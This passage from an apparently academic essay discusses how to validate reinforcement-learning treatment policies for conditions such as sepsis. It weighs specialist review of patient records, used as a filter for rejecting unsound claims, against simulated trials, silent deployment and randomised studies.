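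Such a test is feasible. Suppose reviewers without cases judge 60% of the claims correctly and those with influential cases judge 75% correctly. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 150 independent judgements per group, or 19 reviewers making eight judgements each. Judgements by the same person are likely to be correlated, however, and a correlation of 0.1 would raise the number to about 32 reviewers per group, or 96 across three groups. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited more than twice as many. The researcher should also make several versions of each fault, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one dataset.

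Good results with virtual patients wouldn't guarantee good results with sepsis, because simulated charts have no nursing notes and the reviewers would know that somebody might have planted a fault. Poor results would be more informative. If specialists can't spot a faulty estimate for a simple disease with complete records, they are unlikely to spot one in intensive care.

### Review as a filter

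The case for review is strongest when it is used only to reject claims. As an invented example, suppose half of all claimed improvements are unsound, and 30% of the unsound ones have a fault that is visible in a flagged record. Reviewers catch 80% of those faults and reject 10% of all other claims. A rejection then lowers the chance that a claim is sound from 50% to about 24%, while an approval raises it only to about 57%.

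Approval is weak evidence that a claim is sound here because most faults aren't visible in the records under review. Even if reviewers caught every visible fault and never wrongly rejected a claim, an approved claim would have only a 59% chance of being sound. Checks for the other faults, such as repeating the evaluation with a different reward or with the original timing, would help more than better reviewers. Review is still worth doing because a few hours of a specialist's time cost much less than a trial, and it can keep a claim that depends on readings from a slipped sensor from reaching patients.

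The opposing view is that only a study with new patients can show benefit. Zhao's survey arranges the evidence in six steps: whether the problem is clinically faithful, what the data can identify, value estimates, stress tests, prospective evaluation, and monitoring after launch. Each step relies on the ones below it but can't be replaced by them. Zhao also warns that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the causes, and the same is true of a chart that looks right to a clinician. The survey is one author's narrative review, and nobody has tested its proposed ordering as a method for choosing policies. But the simulated diabetes trial supports its main point, because policies that looked better than the clinician on paper did worse when the researchers tried them.

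Of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review, only three tested their models in people. Two used a simulator and 45 relied only on past records. The two views are compatible if clinicians use review to rule out policies that are not ready for a trial, and nobody treats their approval as a substitute for the trial.

Silent deployment, one of Zhao's intermediate steps, could also improve review. The policy produces recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them, so a clinician could judge each one before the outcome is known, with the patient in front of her and the exact times available. That removes hindsight and supplies most of the missing context. It still can't show how the patient would have done on the recommended treatment. For that, some patients have to receive care guided by the policy while similar patients don't, preferably with random assignment.
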